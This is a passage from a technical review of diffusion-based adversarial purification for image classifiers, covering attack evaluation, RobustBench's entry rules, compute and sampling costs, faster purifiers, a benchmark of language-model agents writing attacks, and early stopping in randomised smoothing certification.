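Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the attacker should be allowed to know and do. Liu and Wei fixed the random noise so that the attack and the final test used the same draws. This makes the purifier deterministic and removes the need for averaging. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, robust accuracy was 71.9% under PGD with changing noise, 59.3% with averaging, and 23.7% with fixed noise. On ImageNet at 4/255, fixing the noise reduced robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. The ImageNet tests used the identity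 approximation, so better gradients would probably lower both figures.

Liu and Wei conclude that most of the reported robustness came from the attacker's difficulty in finding a good direction, and only the remaining 24% or so from purification. They regard gradient averaging as a transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against an average of many purifiers and then faces a single one. The correlation with the best perturbation for the noise in the final test was only 0.17 for the averaged perturbation, and 0.08 for a perturbation made for a different fixed draw of the noise.

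Randomness appears to contribute less when the comparison is with a stronger averaged attack. Fixing the noise removes about 22 percentage points when measured from Li and colleagues' 45.83%, instead of 48, although the two groups used different networks.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test and varied which random draws the attacker knew. A purifier that adds random noise at the start and during denoising lost most of its robustness only if the attacker knew both sets of noise. A version with deterministic denoising lost almost all of its robustness once the attacker knew the starting noise. They argue that such an attack can be realistic, since the attacker might learn the seed or initial state of the random number generator.

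Croce and colleagues take the opposite position and assume that the attacker doesn't know the state of the random number generator. They fixed the seed only to find out whether a defence's effect came from its optimisation or its randomness. This seems the better use of a fixed-seed test, because a well-built system can draw fresh noise that no attacker can predict, and its users benefit from that whether or not it is called purification.

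Even so, the fixed-noise result is a reason for caution about the averaged one. An attacker who knows the noise can do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the true accuracy with known noise is a lower bound on the true accuracy with secret noise, and the measured 45.83% is an upper bound. The gap between 24% and 46% leaves a lot of room for better attacks, even though more iterations and more averaging have stopped helping.

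Fixing the noise also isolates the effect of the purifier's computation. Liu and Wei tested several noise levels, on a scale where DiffPure's usual $t^* = 0.1$ is level 100. With fixed noise, robust accuracy was 0.1% at level 10, 8.6% at level 50, 23.7% at level 100 and 35.3% at level 150. More noise, with the longer denoising it requires, therefore gives some protection that doesn't depend on keeping the noise secret.

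A perturbation that fools the purifier on 20% of runs has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Wang, Fu and colleagues found that 46.3% of images under attack on DiffPure were misclassified on some runs but not on others. A single-try test overstated robustness to ten tries by 17.9 percentage points. They consider ten tries the fairer test when an attacker can resubmit an image and needs only one success, as at a login.

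Single-try tests can estimate average accuracy when each image gets one try, because random variation between draws largely averages out over many images. They can't establish how vulnerable a particular image is, or what happens when the attacker can try again. Kassis and colleagues call such tests statistically invalid, which is right for those two questions but too strong for average accuracy.

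When an attack is tried repeatedly, some of the errors counted against the defence have nothing to do with the attack. In Wang, Fu and colleagues' tests, DiffPure's accuracy on unperturbed images was 90.98% on average, but 76.56% when a single error in the repeated tries counted as a failure. Any robust accuracy measured over repeated tries should therefore be compared with 76.56%. A deterministic classifier has no such gap because it gives the same answer every time.

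A defender can reduce the effect of luck by purifying several copies of an image and taking a majority vote, as Kassis and colleagues suggest. Voting preserved some robustness against norm-bounded attacks, but an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels still reduced accuracy to around zero. That attack limits a measure of perceptual difference instead of the largest change to any colour value, so the result isn't comparable with those at 8/255.

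### Approximate gradients and cheaper stand-ins

By 2026, researchers had largely abandoned the identity approximation for attacking diffusion purifiers. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call it ineffective against these defences. They also find that nine of the eleven diffusion purifiers in their survey are prone to running out of memory when an attacker computes full gradients.

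Liu and Wei's measurements suggest that the approximation fails because it assumes any change to the image passes through the purifier unchanged. With the noise held fixed, the purifier shrank a small neighbourhood of images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. It suppressed changes that made the image less natural and mostly preserved the others. An attack that relies on the approximation probably uses much of its perturbation budget on changes that the purifier will remove.

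A short surrogate purifier does much better because it flattens similar directions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues built their attack, PGDTransfer, on a purifier with a fast deterministic sampler and averaged the gradients over its random runs. They then tested the attacked images on eight other purifiers, none of which they had run during the attack. At ℓ∞ 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average.

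The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because the surrogate and the targets shared the same downstream classifier. Three of the eight targets were also simple filtering or compression methods, so the average doesn't isolate the diffusion purifiers. But the number of denoiser calls in a transferred attack depends on the surrogate's steps, not the target's, so a defender who adds reverse steps increases the compute needed for a direct test but not for a transferred attack. Li and colleagues also warn against adding steps just to complicate the attack, since an attack with enough compute can overcome them.

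## Which defences get tested, and on how many images

A full attack on DiffPure runs the whole defence 4,000 times per image, so researchers usually attack a few hundred images instead of the full test set. The best-known public ranking doesn't accept such defences.

### RobustBench's entry rules

Croce and colleagues, who maintain the RobustBench leaderboard, accept a classifier only if its gradients with respect to the input are generally non-zero, its forward pass is fully deterministic, and it does not run an optimisation loop at inference. They set these conditions to exclude defences that make standard attacks fail without being more robust.

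A random defence can give the same image different labels on different runs, so its robust accuracy on a leaderboard doesn't mean the same thing as a deterministic classifier's. Random noise also makes the attack's gradient estimates less reliable, and averaging over runs doesn't always fix this. Defences that contain an optimisation loop have a different problem, because the loop makes backpropagation "very difficult or extremely expensive". A reliable test of either kind needs an attack designed for the particular defence. That would be a lot of work for the leaderboard's maintainers, who run the standard test on submitted models themselves.

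The ban on randomness alone excludes DiffPure, Lee and Kim's repeated purification, COUP and NADD. The diffusion classifier RDC breaks two rules, since it uses random noise and adjusts the image in five gradient steps. A defender could make DiffPure comply by fixing its noise, because its reverse steps aren't an optimisation. But when Liu and Wei attacked a version with fixed noise, robust accuracy was only 23.7%.

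Certified defences are a partial exception. According to the text in RobustBench's website repository, defences that break the rules often fail to improve robustness much, except those with provable guarantees, such as Cohen and colleagues' randomised smoothing. The maintainers also accept verifiably robust models. However, the leaderboard ranks models by accuracy under attack and doesn't measure certified accuracy, so a smoothed classifier's certificates wouldn't affect its rank.

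The software page that Croce and colleagues maintain still listed all three rules in May 2026. Its table of downloadable CIFAR-10 models for ℓ∞ attacks contained no diffusion purifier. The top entry was an adversarially trained network with 73.71% robust accuracy. Some of the other entries used diffusion models, but only to generate extra training images.

The maintainers promise to lift the restrictions once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded defences. AutoAttack has a version for random defences, which averages gradients over several runs. Nie and colleagues ran both this version and the ordinary one on DiffPure and reported the lower result, about 71%. Later attacks reduced it to about 46%, so AutoAttack isn't yet the reliable test the maintainers want. Researchers also still disagree about how many tries an attacker should get.

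### What a ranking of cheap models leaves out

The maintainers acknowledge that their rules could bias the leaderboard. If the most robust defences depend on random denoising, a ranking of only deterministic classifiers understates how robust a defence can be.

There is little evidence of this so far at the leaderboard's own perturbation budgets. RDC's 75.67% on CIFAR-10 is only about one standard error above the top entry on the software page. The comparison also favours RDC, because models that take less compute to run face more follow-up attacks. The software page lists what seems to be the top CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's review at 73.10% instead of 75.28%, presumably because a later attack fooled it more often than AutoAttack did. Nobody has published a comparable series of attacks on the full version of RDC.

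The objection is more convincing for attacks that a classifier wasn't trained on. RobustBench tests each model on the type of perturbation used in its training, so its ranking is weak evidence of robustness to other types. In the 2022 comparison by Nie and colleagues, DiffPure scored 70.0% under an ℓ∞ attack, 70.9% under an ℓ2 attack and 55.0% under a warping attack. The ℓ∞-trained network scored 4.8% under the warping attack. Better attacks would lower DiffPure's scores, but it would still be far ahead on warping after a drop of 25 points.

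### The same attack on four defences

The table compares the compute needed to test each defence against the same attack, from Li and colleagues, which uses 200 iterations and 20 runs per iteration. It multiplies each defence's denoiser calls per prediction by 4,000 (200 × 20), and then by the number of test images. The times cover only forward passes on one RTX 3090 and use the speeds that Chen and colleagues measured for DiffPure and RDC on CIFAR-10.

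| Defence | Calls per attacked image | Calls for 512 images | Calls for 10,000 images | Time for 512 | Time for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purifier with 5 reverse steps | 20,000 | 10 million | 200 million | 17 hours | 2 weeks |
| DiffPure, 100 steps | 400,000 | 205 million | 4 billion | 2 weeks | 9 months |
| RDC, multi-head | 4 million | 2.1 billion | 40 billion | 5 weeks | 1.8 years |
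| RDC, one class per call | 40 million | 20 billion | 400 billion | 8 months | 12.5 years |

Computing gradients with checkpointing roughly triples these times. Attacking DiffPure would then take about six weeks for 512 images and 2.3 years for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Li and colleagues attacked their 512 images three times to measure random variation, which would take about four months at this speed.

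For an adversarially trained classifier, 200 iterations take only 200 forward and backward passes through one network, which helps explain how Croce and colleagues could evaluate more than 120 models for their leaderboard. Testing 120 defences like DiffPure on the full test set would take about 270 years of chip time.

Images can be attacked independently, so a group with 64 chips could finish the six-week DiffPure test in about 16 hours. Nguyen and colleagues plan to release a version of AutoAttack that runs across several machines. Splitting the work shortens the wait but not the total chip time, so a group without a cluster would still struggle to check a published result.

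### What 512 images can show

Nie and colleagues measured DiffPure's clean accuracy on the whole test set, but its robust accuracy on 512 randomly chosen images. This reduces the computation for the attack by 95%, at the price of a larger sampling error. For a robust accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 46% accuracy, the margin is 4.3 percentage points with 512 images and 1.0 point with 10,000.

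The uncertainty printed in a results table can be much smaller than the sampling margin. Nie and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 70.64 ± 0.39% for DiffPure with the smaller CIFAR-10 classifier, where the sampling margin is 3.9 points. They used the same 512 images throughout, so the ± 0.39 probably reflects only variation between repeated runs.

They claimed a lead of 5.44 points over the best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data, though their table gives 70.64% and 65.24%, a difference of 5.40. If each defence had been tested on its own random sample of 512 images, the margin of error on the difference would be 5.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

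Nie and colleagues also tested the adversarially trained networks on the same 512 images and compared the results with RobustBench's figures for the whole test set. They report that most scores differed by less than 1.5 points. This is true of 16 of the 25 results in their tables, which also include ImageNet, and the largest difference is 3.01 points. They also say that the relative performance of the methods stayed the same, which is nearly right, although three pairs of networks with similar scores swap places.

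Using the same images for both defences cancels out most of the effect of an unusually easy or hard sample. The CIFAR-10 sample seems to have been slightly easy, since 10 of the 11 networks tested against ℓ∞ attacks scored higher on it than on the full test set. The best competitor scored 65.24% on the sample and 63.44% on the full test set. If Nie and colleagues had compared DiffPure's score on the sample with the competitor's leaderboard score, DiffPure's lead would have been 7.2 points instead of 5.4.

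Second, the random error is smaller, because images that both defences get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If the defences disagree on a share $d$ of the images and the lead is $\Delta$, the margin becomes

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

If the two defences disagreed on 20% of the images, the margin of error on DiffPure's lead would be 3.8 points. The lead exceeds the margin as long as they disagree on fewer than about 39% of the images. At these accuracies, they would disagree on 44% if their errors were unrelated. Some images are harder for every classifier, so the actual disagreement is probably lower, and DiffPure's lead was probably real under the attack that Nie and colleagues used.

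The weakness of that attack mattered much more than the sample size, since better attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy by about 25 points. Sample size matters more when two defences have similar accuracy. For example, NADD leads the previous best purifier on ImageNet by 2.07 points. Establishing a lead that small with separate samples would take about 4,400 images per defence, or fewer if both were tested on the same images.

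### Missing rivals and small certified samples

Some defences are also left out of comparisons because testing them takes so much compute. Li and colleagues left RDC out of their attack tests for this reason, so their results don't show whether their own purifier is more robust than RDC.

In other cases, researchers include the rival but use a weaker attack. Nie and colleagues couldn't run AutoAttack on most earlier purifiers because these have optimisation or sampling loops, so they compared all the purifiers using the identity approximation, which ignores the purifier when computing gradients. DiffPure scored 81.40% on CIFAR-10 and an earlier score-based purifier scored 70.01%. Better attacks later reduced these scores to about 46% and 34%. The gap hardly changed, so the weak attack gave the correct ranking even though it badly overstated the robustness of both purifiers.

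Certified results often come from small samples too. Diffusion denoised smoothing takes just under eight minutes on an A100 to certify one ImageNet image using 10,000 noisy copies. At that rate, 1,000 images take more than five days, and the full validation set of 50,000 takes about nine months. Xiao and colleagues tested DensePure on 500 images, and Hedayatnia and colleagues tested their finetuned classifier on 100. The sampling margins on their certified accuracies at a radius of 0.5, which come from the choice of test images, are 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points respectively. The 99.9% confidence typically attached to a certificate doesn't cover this error, because it concerns only the noisy copies of a single image.

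### Attacks written by language models

Testing a defence also takes expert labour, because someone has to understand the code and write an attack for it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models can do this work. They started with 211 papers that described a defence and had public code. Most of the code didn't run even after a few hours of work per paper, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course.

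For each defence, an agent (a language model that can run code and read the results) receives the source code and 1,000 images, and has to return perturbed versions that stay within a set budget. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. The agent works in four stages:

1. It gets the defence to run on an image.
2. It makes the defence differentiable, so that gradients can pass through it.
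3. It tries an attack with a single gradient step.
4. It extends this to a PGD attack with many steps.

The best agent on the 51 research implementations used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first stage for 31 of them, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11, a success rate of about 21%. Most failures therefore happened while the agent was handling the code, before it had a usable gradient. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have.

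In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report 30% for the newer Claude Opus 4 and 37% for several agents combined. These appear to be the latest published scores. In March 2026, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the project's public log of attempts, listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best models of late 2026 would probably score considerably higher, since much of the task is ordinary software work.

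The benchmark does include slow defences, such as the purifier with a self-supervised task, which took 518 times as long as its classifier in the 2022 re-tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced that defence's accuracy from 86.5% to 6.4%, so slow inference doesn't always stop an agent. Agents did worse against defences that denoise. None produced a working attack on DiffPure. Two attacked the score-based purifier, but its accuracy stayed at about 86%, although human researchers had already reduced it to about 34%. An agent's failure to break a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence is robust.

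Agents mainly reduce the cost of expert labour. Model fees in the first version of the benchmark were $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. The reported running time was 24 to 56 hours on one GPU, but it's unclear whether this covers one defence or all 75. Even for one defence, that is far too short for the full attack on DiffPure, which would take about 2,000 hours for 1,000 images on an RTX 3090. An agent could save some GPU time by writing more efficient attack code, as Kassis and colleagues did by hand, but the attack would still have to run the defence thousands of times per image.

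## Purifying in fewer steps

Reverse steps take up nearly all of DiffPure's computation, and most of them seem to add nothing to its robustness. Li and colleagues ran DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with 1 to 100 reverse steps, keeping the amount of starting noise fixed. They used their full-gradient attack to compare DiffPure's random sampler with DDIM, a deterministic one.

| Reverse steps | Clean, random sampler | Clean, deterministic | Robust, random sampler | Robust, deterministic |
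|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.49% | 93.50% | 45.83% | 41.21% |
| 10 | 84.77% | 92.18% | 41.02% | 41.02% |
| 5 | 68.75% | 92.38% | 31.25% | 42.16% |
| 2 | 29.10% | 91.79% | not tested | 41.02% |
| 1 | 17.58% | 91.80% | not tested | 41.41% |

With the deterministic sampler, cutting the number of steps from 100 to one lowers clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Robust accuracy shows no clear drop, since the two figures differ by about a point, which is roughly the variation between repeated runs.

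### Why one sampler survives and the other collapses

Both samplers use the network's noise estimate $\hat{\epsilon}$ to get an estimate $\hat{x}_0$ of the clean image. The deterministic sampler then puts the estimated noise back at a lower strength:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{\text{next}}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_{\text{next}}}\,\hat{\epsilon}$$

On the last step that strength is zero, so the output is $\hat{x}_0$. With a single step, the output is the network's first estimate of the clean image, which is good enough for the classifier at DiffPure's usual $t^* = 0.1$.

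The random sampler adds fresh noise in every step and relies on later steps to remove it. Nothing removes the noise from the last step. In DiffPure's update formula, the fresh noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\beta(t)\,\Delta t}$, which is tiny for short steps and large for long ones. On a scale of 0 to 255, the last step leaves about 1.4 levels of noise with 100 steps, 7 with ten, 13 with five, 30 with two and 58 with one. A single random step therefore leaves more noise in the image than the 41 levels that the defence added at the start. (This assumes that the last step adds noise like the others, which the collapse in clean accuracy suggests.)

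The 100-step random version is still the most robust in the table, by about 4 points. When Nie and colleagues made the same comparison with a weaker attack, randomness appeared to add 31 points, so most of its apparent benefit came from that attack being poorly suited to random defences.

A defender can also make up the remaining 4 points by adding more noise at the start, which takes no denoiser calls. With five deterministic steps at $t^* = 0.13$, Li and colleagues measured 47.85% robust and 89.84% clean accuracy, both close to the results of 100 random steps at $t^* = 0.1$. At $t^* = 0.15$, robust accuracy rose to 49.02% and clean accuracy fell to 87.89%.

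The test was at least as hard for the versions with fewer steps. The same attack needs a hundredth as many denoiser calls against one reverse step as against 100, so exact gradients are much easier to compute for the one-step version.

On an RTX 3090, a prediction took 4.42 seconds with 100 purification steps and 0.060 seconds with one. Each step takes about 0.045 seconds, which leaves roughly 0.015 seconds for the classifier, a large WideResNet-70-16. A prediction with one-step purification therefore takes about four times as long as one from the classifier alone.

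### Training the denoiser on attacked images

A diffusion network learns to remove noise added to clean images, but DiffPure gives it noised images that still contain much of the adversarial perturbation. Li and colleagues propose a purifier, ADBM, that finetunes the network to remove the perturbation along with the noise.

Each training example combines a clean image $x_0$, noise $\epsilon$ and a perturbation $\epsilon_a$:

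$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\left(x_0 + \frac{r_t}{r_T}\,\epsilon_a\right) + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad r_t = \frac{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}{\bar{\alpha}_t}$$

Here $T$ is the noise level at which purification starts, and $r_t$ is the squared ratio of noise to image at level $t$. At $t = T$ the perturbation has its full weight, so $x_t$ is the attacked image with noise added. The weight falls to zero as $t$ does, so the path ends at the clean image. The network must predict $\epsilon$ plus a multiple of $\epsilon_a$, and subtracting its prediction removes both.

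Training finds the perturbations with three PGD steps against the classifier, which classifies the network's one-call estimate of the clean image. The noise and the noise level stay fixed during each search, which avoids averaging over random draws. Finetuning leaves the classifier unchanged and takes 30,000 updates, about a tenth of the original training. When Li and colleagues dropped the classifier from the search, or let the noise or the noise level vary, robust accuracy fell from 47.7% to about 44%.

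With five deterministic steps, ADBM reached 47.7% robust accuracy and DiffPure 42.2%. With one step, the figures were 45.7% and 43.0%. The five-step results vary by about 2 points between runs, so the one-step lead of 2.7 points is not very reliable. ADBM was trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, but it also helped against other kinds. Robust accuracy rose from 60.8% to 63.3% for ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 1, and from 44.3% to 49.6% for attacks that limit the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm).

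Li and colleagues also prove that the expected squared distance between the purified and clean images, after one deterministic step, is at most

$$\frac{(1-\bar{\alpha}_T)\,T}{\bar{\alpha}_T}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ bounds the training loss and the factor $T$ counts timesteps. A loss of zero would mean perfect purification. No network can get there, because a noisy image doesn't determine exactly which noise went into it. The loss also covers only the perturbations that training happened to find, while an attacker can search for new ones against the finished purifier.

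Changing the classifier affects the result more than changing the purifier. With a small vision transformer as the classifier, ADBM trained with the WideResNet reached only 28.9%, and DiffPure reached 25.0%. Retraining ADBM for the transformer raised its result to 30.9%.

### Distilling the whole path into one call

Consistency distillation trains a network to map any point on a deterministic denoising path directly to the path's end. The network learns to give the same output for neighbouring points on the path, so that after training one call can replace many. One Step Control Purification applies this method to defence and also trains on attacked images. Consistency Purification uses it inside randomised smoothing.

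The step-count results suggest that distillation adds little at DiffPure's usual noise level on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary denoiser's first estimate already gives 91.8% clean accuracy. It should help more at higher noise levels, where that estimate is blurry. Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining consistency models with their own high-noise purifier. Developers of a distilled purifier also have little reason to test it weakly, because the exact gradient passes through only one network call.

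### More noise, with a pull back to the input

NADD, a purifier by Nguyen and colleagues, takes 29 steps and 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as 47 times faster than the previous best, Lee and Kim's eight-cycle method, but their timings give a factor of 43.5. DiffPure takes 100 steps and 4.13 seconds, so NADD is 3.8 times faster, roughly in line with the reduction in steps.

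NADD starts with far more noise than DiffPure, about 47 times as much on CIFAR-10 relative to the image. To keep the picture recognisable, it pulls each intermediate image towards a target $\bar{x}_0$, which is the received image plus a random offset with a length between 0.75 and 1.0. Its update simplifies to

$$x_{\text{next}} = (1-w)\,x_{\text{denoised}} + w\,\bar{x}_0$$

where $x_{\text{denoised}}$ is the result of an ordinary reverse step. The offset is meant to keep the output in a ring around the received image, near enough to preserve the content and far enough away not to restore the perturbation.

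I doubt the ring explains much, at least on CIFAR-10. A full-budget perturbation has a length of about 3.5, so the target still contains nearly all of it. If the top noise level is 80, as is usual for this family of models, the published settings also give a $w$ of at least 0.86 whenever the pull is active. Each corrected image is therefore mostly the received image, including the perturbation, and the first few steps discard most of the extra noise.

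When Nguyen and colleagues left the pull on until the end, robust accuracy was close to zero, so the purifying must happen mainly after the pull stops. It stops at a noise level of 0.585, less than twice DiffPure's starting level. More starting noise did improve robustness, up to a level of 16, but that could be because it purified better or only because it made the attacker's gradients noisier.

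On CIFAR-10, NADD's robust accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack and 59.52% under PGD with 200 iterations and 20 runs per iteration. Its short chain made exact gradients practical to compute. The 59.52% is well above ADBM's result, but it comes from NADD's own developers, and DiffPure's history is a reason to test it independently.

The ImageNet record of 44.23% was measured under AutoAttack, and no PGD result is given. If PGD lowered it by as much as on CIFAR-10, it would be about 33%. The table also lists 39.11%, 33.20% and 28.04% for three adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack, but *Divide and Conquer* reports the same figures under PGD. Either one of the labels is wrong, or NADD's 2-point lead comes from comparing scores under two different attacks.

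### Different noise for different images and regions

Giving every image the same amount of noise is wasteful if some need less. *Divide and Conquer* varies the noise within an image. It uses the classifier's internal activations to find the regions that most influence the label. It then adds heavy noise to those regions and light noise elsewhere. The denoiser first fills in the heavily noised regions, using the rest of the image as a guide, and then cleans the whole image.

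Regions filled in by inpainting tend not to match their surroundings. An earlier method fixes this by adding noise and denoising again about 20 times at every step. *Divide and Conquer* replaces these repetitions with one larger addition of noise and one deterministic denoising step, which cuts time and memory by 90% compared with the repeated version of the same method. The purifier still calls the diffusion model twice per timestep, so it makes twice as many calls as DiffPure for the same number of timesteps.

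Its CIFAR-10 robust accuracy was 80.45% under AutoAttack and 59.38% under PGD, both with surrogate gradients. With a larger classifier, the AutoAttack figure rose to 84.83% while the PGD figure stayed at about 60%, which illustrates that the AutoAttack figure is a poor measure of robustness. Even the PGD figure may be too high, because the method uses a hard threshold to choose which regions get heavy noise. The threshold passes no gradient, so a standard attack has no gradient to follow in moving the heavy noise away from its perturbation.

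Sample-specific noise injection (SSNI) instead sets one noise level per input, based on the size of the diffusion model's score. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on speech recordings in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*. SSNI made the AudioPure purifier about 20 times slower and slightly less robust.

### Can the noise do the work alone?

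Bai and colleagues also tried leaving out the denoiser. A speaker verification system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Its equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance rate equals the false rejection rate. The real-time factor is processing time divided by the length of the recording.

| Defence | Error, clean speech | Error, attack that ignores the defence | Real-time factor |
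|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 69.35% | – |
| AudioPure, noise then denoising | 2.90% | 3.85% | 0.078 |
| AudioPure, noise only | 2.80% | 4.05% | 0.007 |

Against an attack that targeted the undefended system, adding noise alone gave almost all of the protection of the full AudioPure in about a tenth of the time. The denoiser made a large difference when the attacker also computed gradients through the defence. The error rate was then 41.60% with added noise alone and 10.40% with the full AudioPure.

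This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results, where every version kept at least one denoiser call. The first call seems necessary, and the other 99 seem mostly redundant.

Bai and colleagues propose a faster replacement, a network that predicts helpful noise for each recording in one pass and mixes it with ordinary random noise. They train it on clean and attacked speech so that the verification system still recognises the speaker. With the stronger noise setting, the error rate under the informed attack was 9.35%, slightly lower than AudioPure's, and the real-time factor was 0.014. The attack ran for only 50 iterations, a quarter as many as Li and colleagues used on images, so these error rates may be too low.

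### Replacing the diffusion purifier

Models other than diffusion models can also purify images. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, use a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a whole image from a subset of its patches. They also train it to turn attacked images back into the clean originals. The autoencoder needs no reverse steps.

Chen and Lu argue that diffusion purifiers make classifiers worse at handling unusual images. Developers train classifiers on pictures with altered colours, but usually train diffusion models only on natural ones, so the purifier makes an oddly coloured picture look more typical. Judging by the paper's quality scores, Chen and Lu's autoencoder typically changes clean ImageNet pictures by about 5 colour levels, compared with about 14 for DiffPure.

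The attacks in their study don't account for the purifier, a setup they call the practical setting. The autoencoder's training loss comes from DISCO, an earlier purifier that lost all its robustness when Lee and Kim attacked it with better gradients. Until someone attacks the autoencoder in the same way, its speed is not a reason to use it against an attacker who knows about the purifier.

Mei and colleagues train a small diffusion model to translate each image into a fixed random pattern assigned to its class, with the patterns orthogonal to one another. The label is the class whose pattern is closest to the output. The output doesn't have to be realistic or sharp, as long as it is closer to the right pattern than to any other, so they could cut the network from 237 million parameters to 9.4 million and use only a few timesteps. The amount of computation also doesn't grow with the number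 of classes, as it does for diffusion classifiers that score each class in turn.

The result takes 27.09 billion operations, about 1/526 of their figure for DiffPure but 24 times their figure for ResNet-18. Their main comparison of robustness uses BPDA, which badly overstated DiffPure's robustness, so it can't establish that the small model is as robust as the large ones. A diffusion-style network doesn't guarantee robustness by itself either, since RDC's multi-head network had none when Chen and colleagues trained it directly to classify.

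### Against current adversarially trained models

The table compares the faster purifiers with a one-pass classifier on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255. It uses the PGD results for the purifiers, because AutoAttack is usually weaker against randomised defences.

| Defence | Reverse steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, random | 100 | 90.49% | 45.83% | Exact |
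| DiffPure, deterministic | 1 | 91.80% | 41.41% | Exact |
| ADBM | 5 | 91.9% | 47.7% | Exact |
| ADBM | 1 | 91.5% | 45.7% | Exact |
| NADD, WideResNet-28-10 | up to 38 | 90.22% | 59.52% | Exact |
| *Divide and Conquer*, WideResNet-28-10 | about 200 | 93.16% | 59.38% | Surrogate |
| Best adversarially trained model in Bunzel's 2026 review | 0 | 93.6% | 75.28% | Exact (AutoAttack) |

The adversarially trained model leads every purifier by more than 15 points. RobustBench's software page seems to list a lower score for it, 73.10%, but it would still lead by more than 13 points. Li and colleagues compared ADBM with a 2023 model that scored 70.72%, so the gap has grown since their tests. Nguyen and colleagues write that NADD beats adversarial training under AutoAttack, but they compare it only with models from 2022 or earlier and rely on the attack most favourable to NADD.

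On ImageNet, NADD's score is below the average in Bunzel's review, but many of the models in that review are larger than NADD's ResNet-50. Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using the same classifier architecture for adversarial training and ADBM on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At ℓ∞ 4/255, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 50.3% robust accuracy and ADBM had 25.2%, while both had 79.5% clean accuracy.

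But ADBM did better against attacks that the classifier wasn't trained on. With an ℓ2 budget of 2 on the same pictures, ADBM's accuracy was 61.3% and the adversarially trained network's was 23.8%. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 1, ADBM's was 63.3% and the 2023 model's was 28.98%.

Part of this advantage disappears if the developer knows which norm to expect. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network trained against ℓ2 attacks scored 89.62% under PGD, while NADD scored 85.15%. NADD also used different settings for its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests, so it wasn't entirely independent of the attack either.

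Purifiers also do well against attackers who can only query the system. After a search attack with 5,000 steps on CIFAR-10, ADBM labelled 91.50% of images correctly, compared with 76.30% for the 2023 model. It labelled 90.39% correctly when the adversarial images were transferred from an undefended classifier. This second result is weak evidence of robustness to a better-prepared attacker, because Wang, Zheng and colleagues' transfer attack, built on a substitute purifier, usually succeeded even with a smaller perturbation budget.

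## Certifying with fewer copies

Diffusion denoised smoothing makes only one denoiser call per noisy copy, so most further savings have to come from using fewer copies. The standard procedure classifies 10,000 or 100,000 copies of every image, however one-sided the vote is. Some methods reduce this number while keeping the full guarantee, and others keep only part of the guarantee.

### Testing one radius and stopping early

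The standard procedure looks for the largest radius it can certify, but a defender often only needs to know whether an image is robust at one radius $r$, chosen in advance. By the radius formula, the image passes if the top class's probability $p$ is above $\Phi(r/\sigma)$, and a few copies are enough to decide this when $p$ is far from the threshold. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives the example of a true $p$ of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. After 1,000 copies, the chance of a wrong decision is about two in a billion, so the other 99,000 copies of a standard run add almost nothing.

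However, the defender can't recheck the usual confidence bound after every batch and stop as soon as it clears the threshold. Each check has up to a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, and these chances add up. Voráček's simplest solution is to check only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and to divide the error allowance $\alpha$ among the checks. The check at $2^k$ copies gets

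$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)}$$

and these shares never add up to more than $\alpha$, however long the sampling continues.

Suppose a defender uses $\sigma = 0.25$ and wants to certify a radius of 0.5 with $\alpha = 0.001$. The threshold is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%. The table applies Voráček's schedule to four invented images, assuming the votes match the stated shares as closely as whole numbers allow.

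| Copies that vote for the top class | Copies used | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 512 | Certified |
| 99% | 4,096 | Certified |
| 90% | 128 | Not certified |
| 60% | 16 | Not certified |

When all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound on $p$ is $\alpha_k^{1/n}$. At 256 copies, $\alpha_k$ is 0.001/72 and the bound is 95.7%, which is too low. At 512 copies, $\alpha_k$ is 0.001/90 and the bound is 97.8%, so the defence stops and issues the certificate. A single check planned in advance would have needed 301 copies, so the option of stopping at any check requires about 200 more copies here.

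The four images take 4,752 copies in total, compared with 40,000 at a fixed 10,000 each. Sampling could continue almost indefinitely for an image with $p$ very close to 97.7%, so the defender needs a cap on copies per image, and images that reach it get no certificate.

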